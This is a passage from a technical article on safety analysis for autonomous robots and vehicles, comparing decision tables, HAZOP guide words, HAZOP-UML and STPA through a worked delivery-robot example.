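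A table can also contain facts that make no difference. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) defines a combination of observations, built-in knowledge and possible beliefs as relevant if removing anything from it would make the system less successful. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing must slow down for people who want to cross, regardless of their number or shirt colour. Their number becomes relevant if the car also aims to save time, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour may be quicker. The facts in the table therefore depend on the system's goals, and the team should review them if somebody adds a goal such as punctual delivery.

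### The belief as a possible cause

The 2022 and 2026 tables differ on the case where a robot is unaware of an object and changes its path. Osborne and colleagues rate this as safe but based on a false understanding, whereas Hawkins and colleagues mark it "not possible". The ratings differ because the option is worded differently. In 2022 the option was to take an alternative route, which a robot might do for many reasons, such as to shorten the trip to its next job. In 2026 it is to change path in order to keep a safe distance from the object, which a robot cannot do if the object is missing from its world model.

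The earlier wording is more useful for finding hazards. Defining an option by its purpose presupposes that the system holds a certain belief, so the analysis omits the lucky outcome. The 2026 table is also inconsistent, because it includes slowing down and stopping as options for the unaware robot, which has no more reason to do either than to take a detour. A team can avoid the problem by writing each option as a command, such as "turn into the side corridor", without giving the reason.

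The final list of scenarios leaves out the belief state, because SACE treats it only as a hypothesised cause. In the completed blind-corner table, six of the 16 combinations are hazardous or potentially so. Without the belief they reduce to three scenarios:

- The robot approaches a blind corner with an object in its path and continues at its current speed.
- It approaches the same corner and object and continues at reduced speed.
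- It has no corner or object ahead and stops suddenly.

Each scenario has at least two possible causes, a false belief and a bad choice. Leaving the cause out of the scenario makes the list shorter and keeps it valid if the designers replace the sensors or the software. It also leaves room for causes the team had not thought of when it drew up the table. If the scenario named a missed detection, the team might fix the detector and close the entry even though the robot could still drive into objects it had detected.

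The system's belief still matters when the team looks for causes, because different faults can produce the same behaviour. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a car whose perception confuses the numbers 30 and 80 on speed signs. From its actions alone, the car seems to break the limit on purpose, but only in low-speed areas. Inspecting its beliefs would show that it is trying to drive at the limit. An engineer who saw only the driving record might tighten the rule on obeying limits, but the car would keep speeding because it would still misread the signs.

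### Beliefs that are wrong in other ways

A yes-or-no table covers only beliefs about whether something is there, but a world model can also correctly include an object and have details about it wrong. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) introduces the term "hazardous internal system state" for a world model that differs significantly from reality, including the system's own condition. The table below gives examples for the delivery robot.

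| Kind of mismatch | World model | Reality | Option that becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | A cardboard box | A crouching person | Pass close by |
| Misplaced | A box beside the wall | A box in the middle of the corridor | Continue at current speed |
| Outdated | The lift doors are open | The doors have begun to close | Drive into the lift |
| Overconfident | The corridor is certainly clear | A glass door that the scanner cannot register | Continue at current speed |
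| Wrong prediction | The person ahead will keep walking away | The person turns back | Continue at current speed |
| Wrong about itself | The robot can stop within half a metre | A wet floor has lengthened its braking distance | Continue at a speed that is safe on a dry floor |

Misclassification often leads to a wrong prediction, because many systems predict an object's movement from its type. In one of Molloy and McDermid's examples, a Tesla interprets the moon as an amber traffic light. Depending on how near the light seemed, the car could slow down for no reason visible to the drivers behind it. Classifications that keep changing are also dangerous. Before a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, Uber's software discarded an object's earlier path each time it reclassified the object.

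Every world model is slightly out of date, because signals take time to reach the sensor and software takes time to process them. Molloy and McDermid include the word "significantly" in their definition for this reason, and a team has to set a numerical threshold for it. Suppose a robot and a person move towards each other at 1 and 1.4 metres per second, and the robot's world model is 0.3 seconds old. They are then 72 centimetres closer than the model shows, which is harmless in a long atrium but dangerous at a doorway.

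Overconfidence matters because a decision rule may act on a belief only when confidence exceeds a threshold. A learned classifier may assign 93 per cent confidence to an object being a pedestrian, but such figures usually lack a robust statistical basis, according to Molloy and McDermid. The algorithms are often most overconfident about inputs that were rare in their training data. These may well be the unusual objects and conditions that a hazard analysis is meant to cover.

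Beliefs about the system itself are easy to leave out because the domain model describes only the surroundings. Suppose a wet floor halves the robot's braking to 0.5 metres per second squared. At 0.62 metres per second, the robot could just stop within half a metre on a dry floor, but now it needs about 69 centimetres. At 0.25 metres per second it needs about 19 centimetres, so the York speed limit is still low enough. The system also needs to detect its own faults. Hawkins and colleagues describe a passenger shuttle that limits itself to a low speed when its long-range sensors fail, but this helps only if the shuttle detects the failure.

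A system can also be wrong about whether it is still inside its operational domain model. SACE gives the example of a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and cannot tell when sleet has become snow.

A team can include these mismatches by replacing yes and no with a few values that matter for safety. For an object in the path, the values might be "nothing", "box" and "person". With three values for what is true, three for what the system believes and four options, the table has 36 rows. Distances and delays need a threshold, such as "more than 20 centimetres from the recorded position", which the team can derive from the robot's stopping distance.

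### Formal models of belief

Even with more values, the table can represent only one definite belief, but what the system's sensors have registered often fits several situations. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) represents a belief as the set of all situations that the system currently considers possible, each with its own past and possible futures. ("Doxastic" means relating to belief.) A belief formation function produces this set from the history of observations and built-in knowledge. The system then looks for an action that belongs to a best strategy in every situation in the set.

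In Rakow's example, an autonomous car has the goal of turning left across the path of an oncoming car. The turn is safe only if the oncoming car is fast, because a slow one would not clear the junction in time. The autonomous car cannot directly detect whether the oncoming car is fast or slow, but it can detect the car's colour, and it treats it as known that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow.

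In one version, the colour sensor swaps red and blue at a distance but works correctly close up. The car starts with a false belief and corrects it after one move. It still decides well because it did not have to commit to a decision before then. Similarly, if the delivery robot misses a box at ten metres, the error matters only if the robot still misses the box when it has to brake. A team should therefore state which moment the belief state in its table describes.

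In another version, the sensor always swaps the colours. A car that turned whenever it believed the oncoming car was slow would avoid every collision, even though it would predict a crash each time. Rakow does not count this as a decision based on belief, because the action contradicts the system's prediction. The rule is also hazardous, because if a technician repaired the sensor without changing the rule, the car would turn in front of slow cars.

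The model also covers indecision. If the autonomous car does not know which of two places it started from, it may need to turn now in one case and drive on in the other, so no single action is best in both. The Decision Safety Analysis table does not include "don't know". Adding it as a third belief value for each fact gives m × 2ᵏ × 3ᵏ rows, or 24 for one fact and 144 for two when there are four options. The system still has to do something when it does not know. As Rakow points out in the later paper, a car that does not know whether the road ahead is slippery cannot and should not stop instantly. The designers therefore need to choose a default option for uncertainty and analyse it like any other.

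Rakow's main theorem is that an algorithm can determine in advance whether any way of forming beliefs would let a system achieve its goals by acting on its beliefs, whatever the environment does. The designers supply a model of the domain, the observations and knowledge available to the system, the beliefs it can represent and its goals in order of priority. If there is a suitable way of forming beliefs, the algorithm can construct it. Decision Safety Analysis starts from a false belief and is used to identify the harm that could follow, whereas this check could show early that the planned sensors will never support good enough beliefs.

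The proof applies to a finite model, and the worked example covers a few squares of road. The method treats the model of the domain as the truth, and Rakow leaves the gap between that model and the real world to later design steps. The built-in knowledge may also be false, as "red cars are fast" would be on a real road. A design can therefore pass the check and still fail in a building that differs from the model.

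### Why a sound planner can fail

The same gap explains how a planner with no faults of its own can cause an accident. Molloy and McDermid point out that the part of a system that makes decisions has to treat the world model as true, because it has nothing else to check it against. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes how the system's internal state can lose the location of an obstacle, so that the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. When the obstacle reappears, the delay in carrying out commands may leave too little time to stop.

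A separate safety check that can overrule the planner fails in the same way if it relies on the same world model. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studies such checks, called safety filters. The filter uses a learned world model to predict the result of a proposed action, estimates whether the system could still avoid failure afterwards, and substitutes a safer action if the estimate is too low. Because the filter learns its estimates inside the world model, it overestimates the system's ability to avoid failure when the model predicts safer outcomes than would actually occur.

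The researchers tested this with a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. The world model learned from 1,500 journeys, none of which included a slippery zone that made the car travel one and a half times as fast as in training. When they added the zone, the cars with existing filters collided. One of those filters judged uncertainty by how much several predictions disagreed, and the disagreement stayed low because the predictions were all wrong in much the same way.

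Cao and Bansal's remedy compares each prediction with the sensor readings a moment later. When recent errors are larger, the filter considers a wider range of possible states, and it judges the proposed action by the worst of them. The errors rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time. The method also reduced failures in other simulations and on physical hardware. Its mathematical guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the filter's margin, but does not bound the number of collisions.

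The comparison also works only if the sensors can detect the mismatch. If a robot's laser scanner misses a glass door, the robot predicts an empty corridor and then observes one, so the difference between prediction and observation stays small until the collision. To detect the mismatch earlier, designers need a source of information that does not also miss glass.

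## Applying guide words to decisions

The table of options and beliefs identifies dangerous choices but does little to explain how the system could come to make them. A robot may be unaware of a blind corner because its map is out of date, because its camera is dirty or because the answer came a second too late. Osborne and colleagues look for such causes by applying guide words to the steps that lead to a dangerous choice. Guide words are short prompts, such as "no", "more" and "late", that each suggest one way a step could go wrong.

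### From pipework to worksheets

Guide words come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical process industry developed in the 1960s and 1970s. A team took a section of pipework and combined each property of its contents with each guide word in turn. "Temperature" and "more" gave a temperature that was too high, and "flow" and "reverse" gave a product flowing backwards. The prompts are crude, but they make a team consider possibilities it might not otherwise have raised. The team looks for departures from what the designers intended, whether or not a component has failed, so HAZOP can also cover a bad choice by a robot that is working properly.

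The team records each combination as a line on a worksheet. For the delivery robot, one line might contain these entries:

- Element: the understanding point "Is there a blind corner in the path?"
- Guide word: no.
- Deviation: there is a blind corner, but the robot's answer is "no".
- Cause: a bag left against a desk blocks the view, and the map does not show a corner there.
- Consequence: the robot keeps its speed and hits somebody who steps out from behind the desk.
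- Safeguard: the building management system enforces a lower speed near blind corners, but only near those formed by walls.
- Action: require the robot to detect that its depth camera cannot see as far as usual at that place.

The team can fill in the first two entries mechanically, but the deviation takes some interpretation. "No" could also mean that the robot gives no answer at all, which needs its own line because a different fault would cause it. The safeguard entry covers only measures already in the design. If they are sufficient, the team can leave the action blank.

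### Earlier use on automated advice and driving

Engineers had applied HAZOP to automated decisions before the York group developed its method. In *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, Downes and Chung used it on the function that advises a drone when to avoid another aircraft. The drone has to stay at least 500 feet away horizontally. They treated the command to manoeuvre and data such as direction, distance and speed as elements, much as a chemical engineer treats the temperature in a pipe.

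The worked example applies the guide word "no" to the manoeuvre command. The drone does not manoeuvre, and the stated cause is its failure to detect the other aircraft. But a drone that detected the aircraft and still held its course would produce the same deviation, so the analysis of a decision needs entries under "cause" for both a false belief and a bad choice.

Downes and Chung left out the guide words "part of" and "other than" and added "conflicting". Their drone's controller has several layers of behaviour with different goals and priorities, so two layers can call for different manoeuvres. "Conflicting" would also suit a delivery robot whose route planner commands a detour while its collision check commands a stop.

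Downes and Chung also pointed out that HAZOP treats a process as running steadily at a set point, as a chemical plant usually does, whereas an autonomous vehicle constantly adjusts to others that are adjusting to it. Two robots that meet in a corridor might both steer to the same side, although neither has departed from its design. To address this limitation, they proposed combining HAZOP with STPA and simulations of the moving vehicles.

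For road vehicles, Molloy and McDermid give three prompts that a team can apply to the whole vehicle before anyone has designed its parts. They are "omission" (the brake fails to hold a stationary car on a slope), "commission" (the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there) and "incorrect" (the car steers too little to get round a bend). Hawkins, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, also looks for deviations in an automated vehicle's behaviour, and combines each hazard with a particular operating situation.

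### The sets of guide words compared

SHARD, which dates from the 1990s, adapted HAZOP for computer-based systems and reduced the guide words to five. Each describes a way in which a service, such as a message or a movement, can go wrong:

- Omission: the service never happens.
- Commission: the service happens when nothing calls for it.
- Early: it happens too soon, by the clock or relative to other events.
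- Late: it happens too late, again by the clock or relative to other events.
- Value: it happens at the right time but with the wrong content.

In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues keep the classic HAZOP words but warn that analysts must interpret them carefully for perception. They interpret five of the words and suggest two more. The table compares these with the classic meanings and the closest SHARD words, which match only approximately.

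| Classic HAZOP word | Classic meaning | Nearest SHARD word | SACE reading for perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No or not | The intended thing does not happen | Omission | None given |
| More | A quantity is too high | Value | The system detects several objects when there is only one |
| Less | A quantity is too low | Value | The system detects fewer objects than there are |
| As well as | Something extra happens | Commission | The system classifies an extra area as navigable, besides the intended route |
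| Part of | Only some of it happens | Omission or value | The system detects only part of an object |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Value | None given |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | Value | The system classifies an object as something it is not |
| Early, late | The time is wrong by the clock | Early, late | None given |
| Before, after | The order is wrong | Early, late | None given |
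| No classic word | | Omission or value | Intermittent: detection or classification comes and goes |
| No classic word | | Value | Erroneous but credible: the information is wrong but believable |

SHARD's shorter list saves time, but "value" has to cover many kinds of error. Molloy and McDermid went back to the classic words for cameras because SHARD assumes fairly simple data, such as a single number. In a camera image, a wrong "value" could be a missed child, a phantom lorry or a misjudged distance, and an analyst might consider only one of these. A decision among four options is much simpler than an image, so SHARD's words are probably sufficient for the choice itself.

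Even a familiar guide word can have more than one meaning. In SACE, "as well as" means that the robot overestimates the free space, so it may drive into something. Molloy and McDermid use it to mean that the robot detects an object that is not there, which may make it stop for no reason. A team that adopts only one meaning could overlook the other hazard, so it should write down what each word means for each kind of element before starting the worksheet.

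Molloy and McDermid also dropped "before" and "after", because they were interested in what the world model contains, not the order in which objects entered it. They kept "reverse" for a change of sign, such as when an approaching pedestrian seems to be walking away. Like Hawkins and colleagues, they added "intermittent", since an analyst who has dealt with missed objects under "no" may not consider one that appears and disappears. The fatal collision in Tempe involved both "late" and "intermittent". Uber's software identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before the impact, after repeatedly changing its classification of her.

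### Deviations and causes

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes further guide words for systems that use AI. Chambers argues that HAZOP was designed for predictable systems and fails to capture risks such as dependence on training data. The example is a driverless flatbed vehicle that carries materials around a factory. Colin Chambers works in the science division of the UK's Health and Safety Executive, but the presentation does not necessarily reflect the regulator's policy.

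Some of the new guide words name a deviation, meaning something that goes wrong at a particular step, while others name a possible cause of a deviation. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an observer who knew the true situation could recognise the problem without knowing the system's history or training.

| Word | Example | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent (SACE) | The robot detects a person, loses them and detects them again | A deviation |
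| Erroneous but credible (SACE) | The robot's estimate of its position is wrong by 30 centimetres | A deviation that simple checks may not catch |
| Misinterpretation (Chambers) | The vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | A deviation, close to "other than" |
| Overconfidence (Chambers) | The vehicle is too sure that it can clear an obstacle | A deviation: "more" applied to confidence |
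| Drift (Chambers) | The vehicle's performance worsens over time and its movements become erratic | Mainly a cause |
| Bias amplification (Chambers) | The vehicle is worse at detecting dark objects | Mainly a cause |
| Generalisation failure (Chambers) | The vehicle does not respond properly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | A cause |

"Drift" is the clearest case of overlap. Chambers uses it as a guide word and, on the same line of the worksheet, lists "concept drift" as a possible cause. Concept drift is a change in the world that makes what a system has learned less accurate, such as a factory introducing a new type of pallet. The deviation would be the vehicle missing the pallet.

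The distinction affects how widely the team looks for causes. If a line starts with "generalisation failure", the obvious remedy is more varied training data. If it starts with "the vehicle does not respond to an obstacle", the team also has reason to consider a dirty lens, a delayed message or a rule that gives the wrong response.

Chambers's worksheet does not show that analysts find more hazards with the new guide words, because it is a conceptual example and all five of its deviations could be written with classic ones. The new words may still be useful reminders, since an engineer who has never worked with machine learning might not think to apply "more" to a confidence score. Teams could keep "misinterpretation" and "overconfidence" as guide words and use the other three as a checklist when they fill in the causes.

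### A blind corner and a stop, word by word

The table below applies a full set of guide words to two points in the delivery robot's journey. The set combines the classic words with SHARD's "commission" and the two additions in SACE. In every row except "commission", the robot should stop and wait at the decision point because there is an object in its path.

| Guide word | Understanding point: is there a blind corner? | Decision point: stop and wait |
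|---|---|---|
| No, or omission | There is a corner, but the robot answers "no" or gives no answer | The robot does not stop |
| Commission | The robot answers "yes" in an open corridor | It stops although its path is clear |
| More | It registers two corners where there is one | It brakes harder or waits longer than necessary |
| Less | It registers one corner where there are two, and speeds up before the second | It brakes too gently |
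| As well as | It registers the real corner and a phantom one | It stops but completes a turn, and its rear swings into somebody |
| Part of | It registers that there is a corner but not where | It stops but does not wait |
| Reverse | It places the corner behind itself instead of ahead | It speeds up |
| Other than | It takes the corner for a doorway | It makes a detour through a forbidden zone |
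| Early | It answers "yes" long before the corner and slows down too soon | It stops well short of the object and blocks a doorway |
| Late | It answers "yes" when it can no longer slow down in time | It brakes when it can no longer stop in time |
| Before | It checks for corners before it has loaded the map of a new floor | It stops before it is clear of the lift doors |
| After | It checks for corners after it has set its speed | It stops only after it has tried to squeeze past |
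| Intermittent | Its answer keeps changing, and so does its speed | It stops, starts and stops again, so people cannot tell when to pass |
| Erroneous but credible | Its map shows the corner two metres further on than it is | Does not apply, because a command is not information |

Some lines repeat others. For example, "as well as" adds nothing to "more" at the understanding point, so the team can note this and move on, as Molloy and McDermid recommend. "Commission" is worth adding for decisions because the classic list has no exact equivalent. It leads the team directly to the sudden stop in an open corridor, which Osborne and colleagues rated as potentially unsafe.

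The error in the "erroneous but credible" line needs a different kind of safeguard. A simple check could reject a map that placed a corner in the middle of a room, but a corner placed two metres too far along the corridor looks reasonable, and the robot would slow down only after passing the real one. To catch this error, the robot needs a second source of information, such as its depth camera.

A deviation is not necessarily a hazard, so the team has to work out what the system would do next in each case. Molloy and McDermid describe a Tesla that displayed a cloud formation as a lorry crossing the road. They considered this unlikely to be dangerous, because the lorry would disappear from the display as the car drove on. In another example, a detector at a level crossing missed a pedestrian who was partly hidden behind another. They thought this was arguably still safe, because the system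 had detected the pedestrian most exposed to danger.

### When "early" and "late" add nothing

When a decision is purely logical, "early" and "late" can duplicate other guide words. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, which applies SHARD to a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. A purely logical decision applies a rule to some facts, such as "if the object is a person, wait; if it is a box, go round it". If the robot applies this rule too early, before it has classified the object properly, it may choose the wrong option, which the team has already recorded under "value". If it applies the rule too late, it has no decision when it needs one, which the team has already recorded under "omission".

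A late decision can be treated as a missing one only if it has no effect when it arrives. Suppose a robot should stop before it enters a lift, but the command comes two seconds late. For those two seconds, the robot behaves as if there were no command. It then stops between the doors, which could not happen if the command had never come. The remedy is also different. Designers could give the command a time limit, after which the robot discards it and reassesses the situation.

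Timing matters whenever a decision leads to a physical action. Suppose, as before, that the robot travels at 1 metre per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. To slow to the York limit of 0.25 metres per second, it needs about 97 centimetres:

1 × 0.5 + (1² − 0.25²) ÷ (2 × 1) ≈ 0.97

If the robot registers the corner only when it is half a metre away, it will reach the corner at full speed just as the brakes begin to work, so the answer "yes" would be correct but too late to be useful. The team can use this calculation to require that the robot register every blind corner at least 97 centimetres before the point where the lower speed applies, plus a margin for error.

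A decision can also be late because the system is waiting for a reply from outside, as Waymo's cars were during the San Francisco power failure. A team could have identified this hazard by applying the guide word "late" to those replies, provided it also asked how long the delay would be if the whole fleet needed a reply at once.

A decision point such as "stop and wait" includes a logical choice and a physical action. The team can apply the guide words "omission", "commission" and "value" to the choice, and use the timing words only for the command and the movement. If the team leaves out a guide word, it should record the reason so that a reviewer knows this was deliberate.

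### HAZOP-UML and the number of lines

The length of the worksheet depends on how the team divides the system into elements, and HAZOP has no fixed rule for this. In *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, Guiochet takes the elements from software design diagrams. The analyst lists each element's attributes and combines each attribute with the guide words that have a defined meaning for it.

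One of his examples is a robotic walking aid that helps elderly patients to stand up. The use case for standing up includes the condition that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and may fall. Applying six guide words to the use case's nine conditions produces 54 possible deviations. Messages between the patient and the robot add more deviations, because each message has up to five attributes, including its timing, recipient and content. There are 29 combinations of attribute and guide word for a single message.

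Guiochet reports figures for three robots. The table adds together the deviations from use cases and from sequence diagrams.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst could interpret | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot with an arm, working alongside people | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
| Walking aid for elderly patients | 993 | 297 | 16 |
| Factory robot that carries boxes of parts | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

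Osborne and colleagues object that this approach quickly leads to a "state explosion", but Guiochet reports that none occurred and that each study took less than half a month of one person's work. The number of lines grows in proportion to the number of elements, so a tenth condition in the walking aid's use case would add six lines. The full table of options and beliefs grows much faster.

The York group has a stronger case when it calls the method unfocused. For the factory robot, the analyst could interpret only 6 per cent of the deviations. Many lines also led to the same hazards, although Guiochet does not consider this a problem as long as the analyst finds the hazards. For the walking aid, the analyst examined another 215 deviations from a state machine diagram. These revealed further causes and recommendations but no new hazards.

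Guiochet acknowledges that neither the diagrams nor the worksheets explicitly include environmental conditions, such as the level of light, which could change both a deviation and its consequences. For example, one line of a delivery robot's worksheet could cover the same corridor at noon and after dark. Decision Safety Analysis includes such conditions from the start if the domain model contains them.

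### The targeted HAZOP

Osborne and colleagues reduce the work by applying guide words only where the decision table has already found danger:

1. The team takes the hazardous scenarios from the table.
2. It marks the points in the activity diagram that could contribute to those scenarios.
3. It applies the guide words at the marked points and looks for causes.
4. It writes safety requirements that deal with the causes.

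For the blind corner, the team would mark the question of whether there is a corner and the decision about what to do. If a choice elsewhere in the journey could only cause a delay, the team would leave out the steps that affect only that choice.

The saving depends on the ratings in the table. A team that rates stopping and waiting as "safe but inefficient", as Osborne and colleagues did, has no reason to examine the wait. If it instead used SACE's rating of a possible obstruction, it would apply "more" to the waiting time and might ask how long the robot could block an escape route. Wrongly rating an outcome as safe can therefore remove a real hazard from the rest of the analysis.

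### York's comparison with a full HAZOP

When Osborne and colleagues applied their method to the delivery robots, they obtained 32 safety requirements, three for the building management system and 29 for the robots. To check whether the targeted approach had missed anything, they also carried out a full HAZOP-UML on every logical point in the activity diagrams. This took a great deal of time and produced 834 lines, but it added no requirements for the robots to those from the decision analysis and the targeted HAZOP.

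The result supports the idea behind the targeted method. If the points that the team excluded had contained important hazards, some of the 834 lines should have led to new requirements. The team apparently lost nothing by leaving those points out for this robot in this building. Leaving points out could save considerable work over the life of a project, because a team has to revise its worksheet whenever the design changes.

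The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether the method finds all the hazards. Both analyses used the same activity diagrams, so anything missing from the diagrams was probably missing from both analyses. For example, if the diagrams had no step for a person picking up the robot and putting it down elsewhere, neither analysis would have applied a guide word to that event.

The York group also did not fully test Guiochet's method, because they applied the guide words to activity diagrams instead of his sequence diagrams. The 834 lines therefore do not show whether applying "late" and "no" to messages, such as the building management system's reply about a door, would have revealed more.

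Counting requirements can also understate what a full HAZOP finds. One of the 32 requirements is that the robot shall be aware of blind corners on its planned path. A full HAZOP could uncover a dozen new reasons why the robot might not be aware of one, such as an old map or a dirty lens, and none would need a new requirement at that level of detail. The engineers building the detector would still want to know about them. The reported result also covers only requirements for the robots, so it is unclear whether the full HAZOP added any for the building.

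The researchers were also assessing their own method. If they already knew the 32 requirements when they carried out the full HAZOP, they may have been inclined to treat a slightly different finding as one they already had. Two teams that had not seen each other's results would have made a fairer comparison. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that they tried the method on only one robot system in a controllable environment, and they do not claim that the result would apply elsewhere.

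A team can still use the targeted HAZOP without relying entirely on this comparison. The team could apply the full set of guide words to a random sample of the points it excluded, and extend the analysis if this turns up a new hazard or a new cause of a known one.

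## Finding unsafe control actions with STPA

A team that applies guide words to one step at a time can miss a danger that arises between two machines, each of which follows its own rules correctly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks at the commands that pass between the parts of a system. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
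2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous in a particular context. Failing to give a command also counts.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might not take effect.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an injury, damage to the building or an undelivered package. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions in the environment are at their worst. The designers must have some control over that state. A wet floor is therefore not a hazard in STPA, but a robot that is moving too fast for a wet floor is. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about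 seven to ten. A team might start with three for the delivery robot:

- Collision: the robot is moving and cannot stop before it reaches a person or an object.
- Obstruction: the robot is stationary where it blocks people's way or where they could fall over it.
- Straying: the robot enters an area where it is not allowed, such as the stairs.

The team turns each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. For the collision hazard, the constraint is that the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person or an object.

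In the control structure, arrows pointing down are commands and arrows pointing up are feedback. A simple version for the York building might have three controllers:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot HQ | The robots' jobs | Assign or cancel a delivery | Each robot's position and battery charge |
| Building management system | Doors, the lift and speed limits near blind corners | Open, close, change floor, lower the limit | Positions of the doors, the lift and the robots |
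| The robot's own controller | Motors and brakes | Drive, steer, stop | Camera and scanner readings, wheel speed |

The last column follows from each controller's responsibilities. For example, the robot must stay still until its path is clear, so it has to know whether the path is clear, which requires a sensor that covers the floor directly in front of it. If there is no such sensor, the team may notice while still drawing the diagram. An arrow shows only that a command or feedback can be sent, so the team must still ask what happens if it does not arrive or has no effect.

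### The process model and the control algorithm

Each controller has a process model, which contains its beliefs about what it controls and about its surroundings, and a control algorithm, which chooses commands based on those beliefs. The same terms apply to people, though a person's process model is usually called a mental model.

Leveson and Thomas illustrate a false belief with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed, and sensors in the legs were meant to detect the landing. But unfolding the legs also produced false signals, and the software requirements did not mention them. The software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. In training slides, Thomas (2024) traces an accident of this kind through the control loop, from the vibration of the legs to a false touchdown signal, a false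 belief that the spacecraft is on the ground, and an unsafe command that would have been right if the belief had been true.

Most of these ideas have a counterpart in Decision Safety Analysis:

| Decision Safety Analysis | STPA |
|---|---|
| Real-world state | Context of the control action |
| Belief state | Contents of the process model at that moment |
| Understanding point | Updating the process model from feedback |
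| Decision point | Choice of a command by the control algorithm |
| Option | Giving or not giving a control action |
| Hazardous scenario | Unsafe control action |

Besides the yes-or-no facts in a York table, the process model can include beliefs about how quickly the robot brakes, whether an earlier command worked and what another controller is about to do.

### Four ways in which "stop" can be unsafe

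Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context has to be the actual situation. "The robot drives on when it wrongly believes that the corridor is empty" would be incorrect, because the false belief is a cause, and causes are identified in the next step. Hawkins and colleagues keep beliefs out of their hazardous scenarios for the same reason.

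There are four types of error. In the table below, "stop" is a continuous command, so the robot stays still for as long as its controller keeps sending the command.

| Type | Example for the delivery robot | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The controller does not command a stop when a person blocks the corridor ahead | Collision |
| Given when harmful | It commands a stop in an open corridor with somebody walking close behind | Obstruction |
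| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It commands a stop at 1 metre per second when an object is less than half a metre away | Collision |
| Ended too soon or held too long | It releases the stop while a person is still in front of the robot, or holds it in an escape route after a fire alarm | Collision or obstruction |

The half metre is the robot's braking distance at that speed on a dry floor, if it decelerates at 1 metre per second squared. A wet floor that halves the deceleration doubles the distance to a metre, so the constraint has to depend on speed and grip. Braking too gently belongs under "given" because Leveson and Thomas count giving a command in the wrong amount or direction as a harmful way of giving it.

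If the robot had separate "stop" and "go" commands, neither would have a duration. Releasing the stop too soon would then appear as giving "go" too early, so the team would still find the problem.

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021) points out that regulations often recommend emergency stops to avoid collisions, but that a robot could injure someone by stopping while dressing them or helping them keep their balance.

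Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, meaning that any unsafe use of a command fits one of them. A team can still miss an unsafe use if the control structure lacks a command or nobody thinks of the person walking behind.

### Tracing an unsafe stop to a false belief

Suppose the robot stops for somebody who then crouches in front of it to pick up some papers. The robot releases the stop and drives into them. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might act unsafely, which in this case could be:

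- The controller fails. For example, it restarts and begins to drive before it has checked the path.
- The control algorithm is inadequate. A rule might release the stop after ten seconds regardless of what is in the path.
- Another controller gives an unsafe command, such as an order from Robot HQ to resume the delivery.
- The process model is wrong, so the robot treats the path as clear.

If the process model is wrong, the team has to find out why. The handbook lists four possibilities, and each needs a different remedy:

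| Fault in the feedback | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback is incorrect | A reflection from the polished floor makes the person appear further away | A second type of sensor |
| The feedback is correct, but the controller misinterprets or ignores it | The camera returns no reading at very close range, and the software treats this as empty space | Treat a missing reading as "unknown" |
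| The feedback arrives late or not at all | The software is overloaded, so its latest image is two seconds old | Discard old images and stay still |
| The design does not provide the feedback | No sensor covers the floor directly in front of the wheels | Add a sensor |

Take the missing camera reading. The complete loss scenario is that the robot has stopped, the person crouches too close for the camera to measure the distance, the software records the path as clear, and the control algorithm releases the stop. The algorithm has followed its rule correctly. The constraint is the inverse of the unsafe control action:

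*The robot must keep commanding the stop while a person is in its path.*

The scenario adds a more specific requirement that the robot must not treat a missing close-range reading as evidence that the path is clear. But this makes the robot more likely to stay stopped too long. If the camera lens is dirty, the robot might never move again, even in an escape route. The team therefore also needs a constraint on how long the robot may stay stopped and a safe way to move it, such as a call for help.

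A loss scenario can also begin with a safe command. The robot may command a stop in good time but slide on a wet floor, or its brakes may not receive the command. In its table, Decision Safety Analysis assumes that the robot carries out the option it has chosen, so the table does not cover these cases.

Leveson and Thomas warn against replacing scenarios with a list of single causes, such as "camera failure" or "loss of power", because a list doesn't show how causes combine. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, calls writing scenarios the most challenging step, because it relies heavily on engineers' knowledge and experience and had no systematic method. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal process, meant to help newcomers who get stuck and to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

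### What a table of options can miss

Suppose the robot is entering the lift when a passenger inside steps towards it. The robot stops with its rear half still in the doorway, which is the right response to a person in its path. The building management system keeps the doors open for ten seconds after a robot's request, then treats the robot as inside and commands the doors to close on it.

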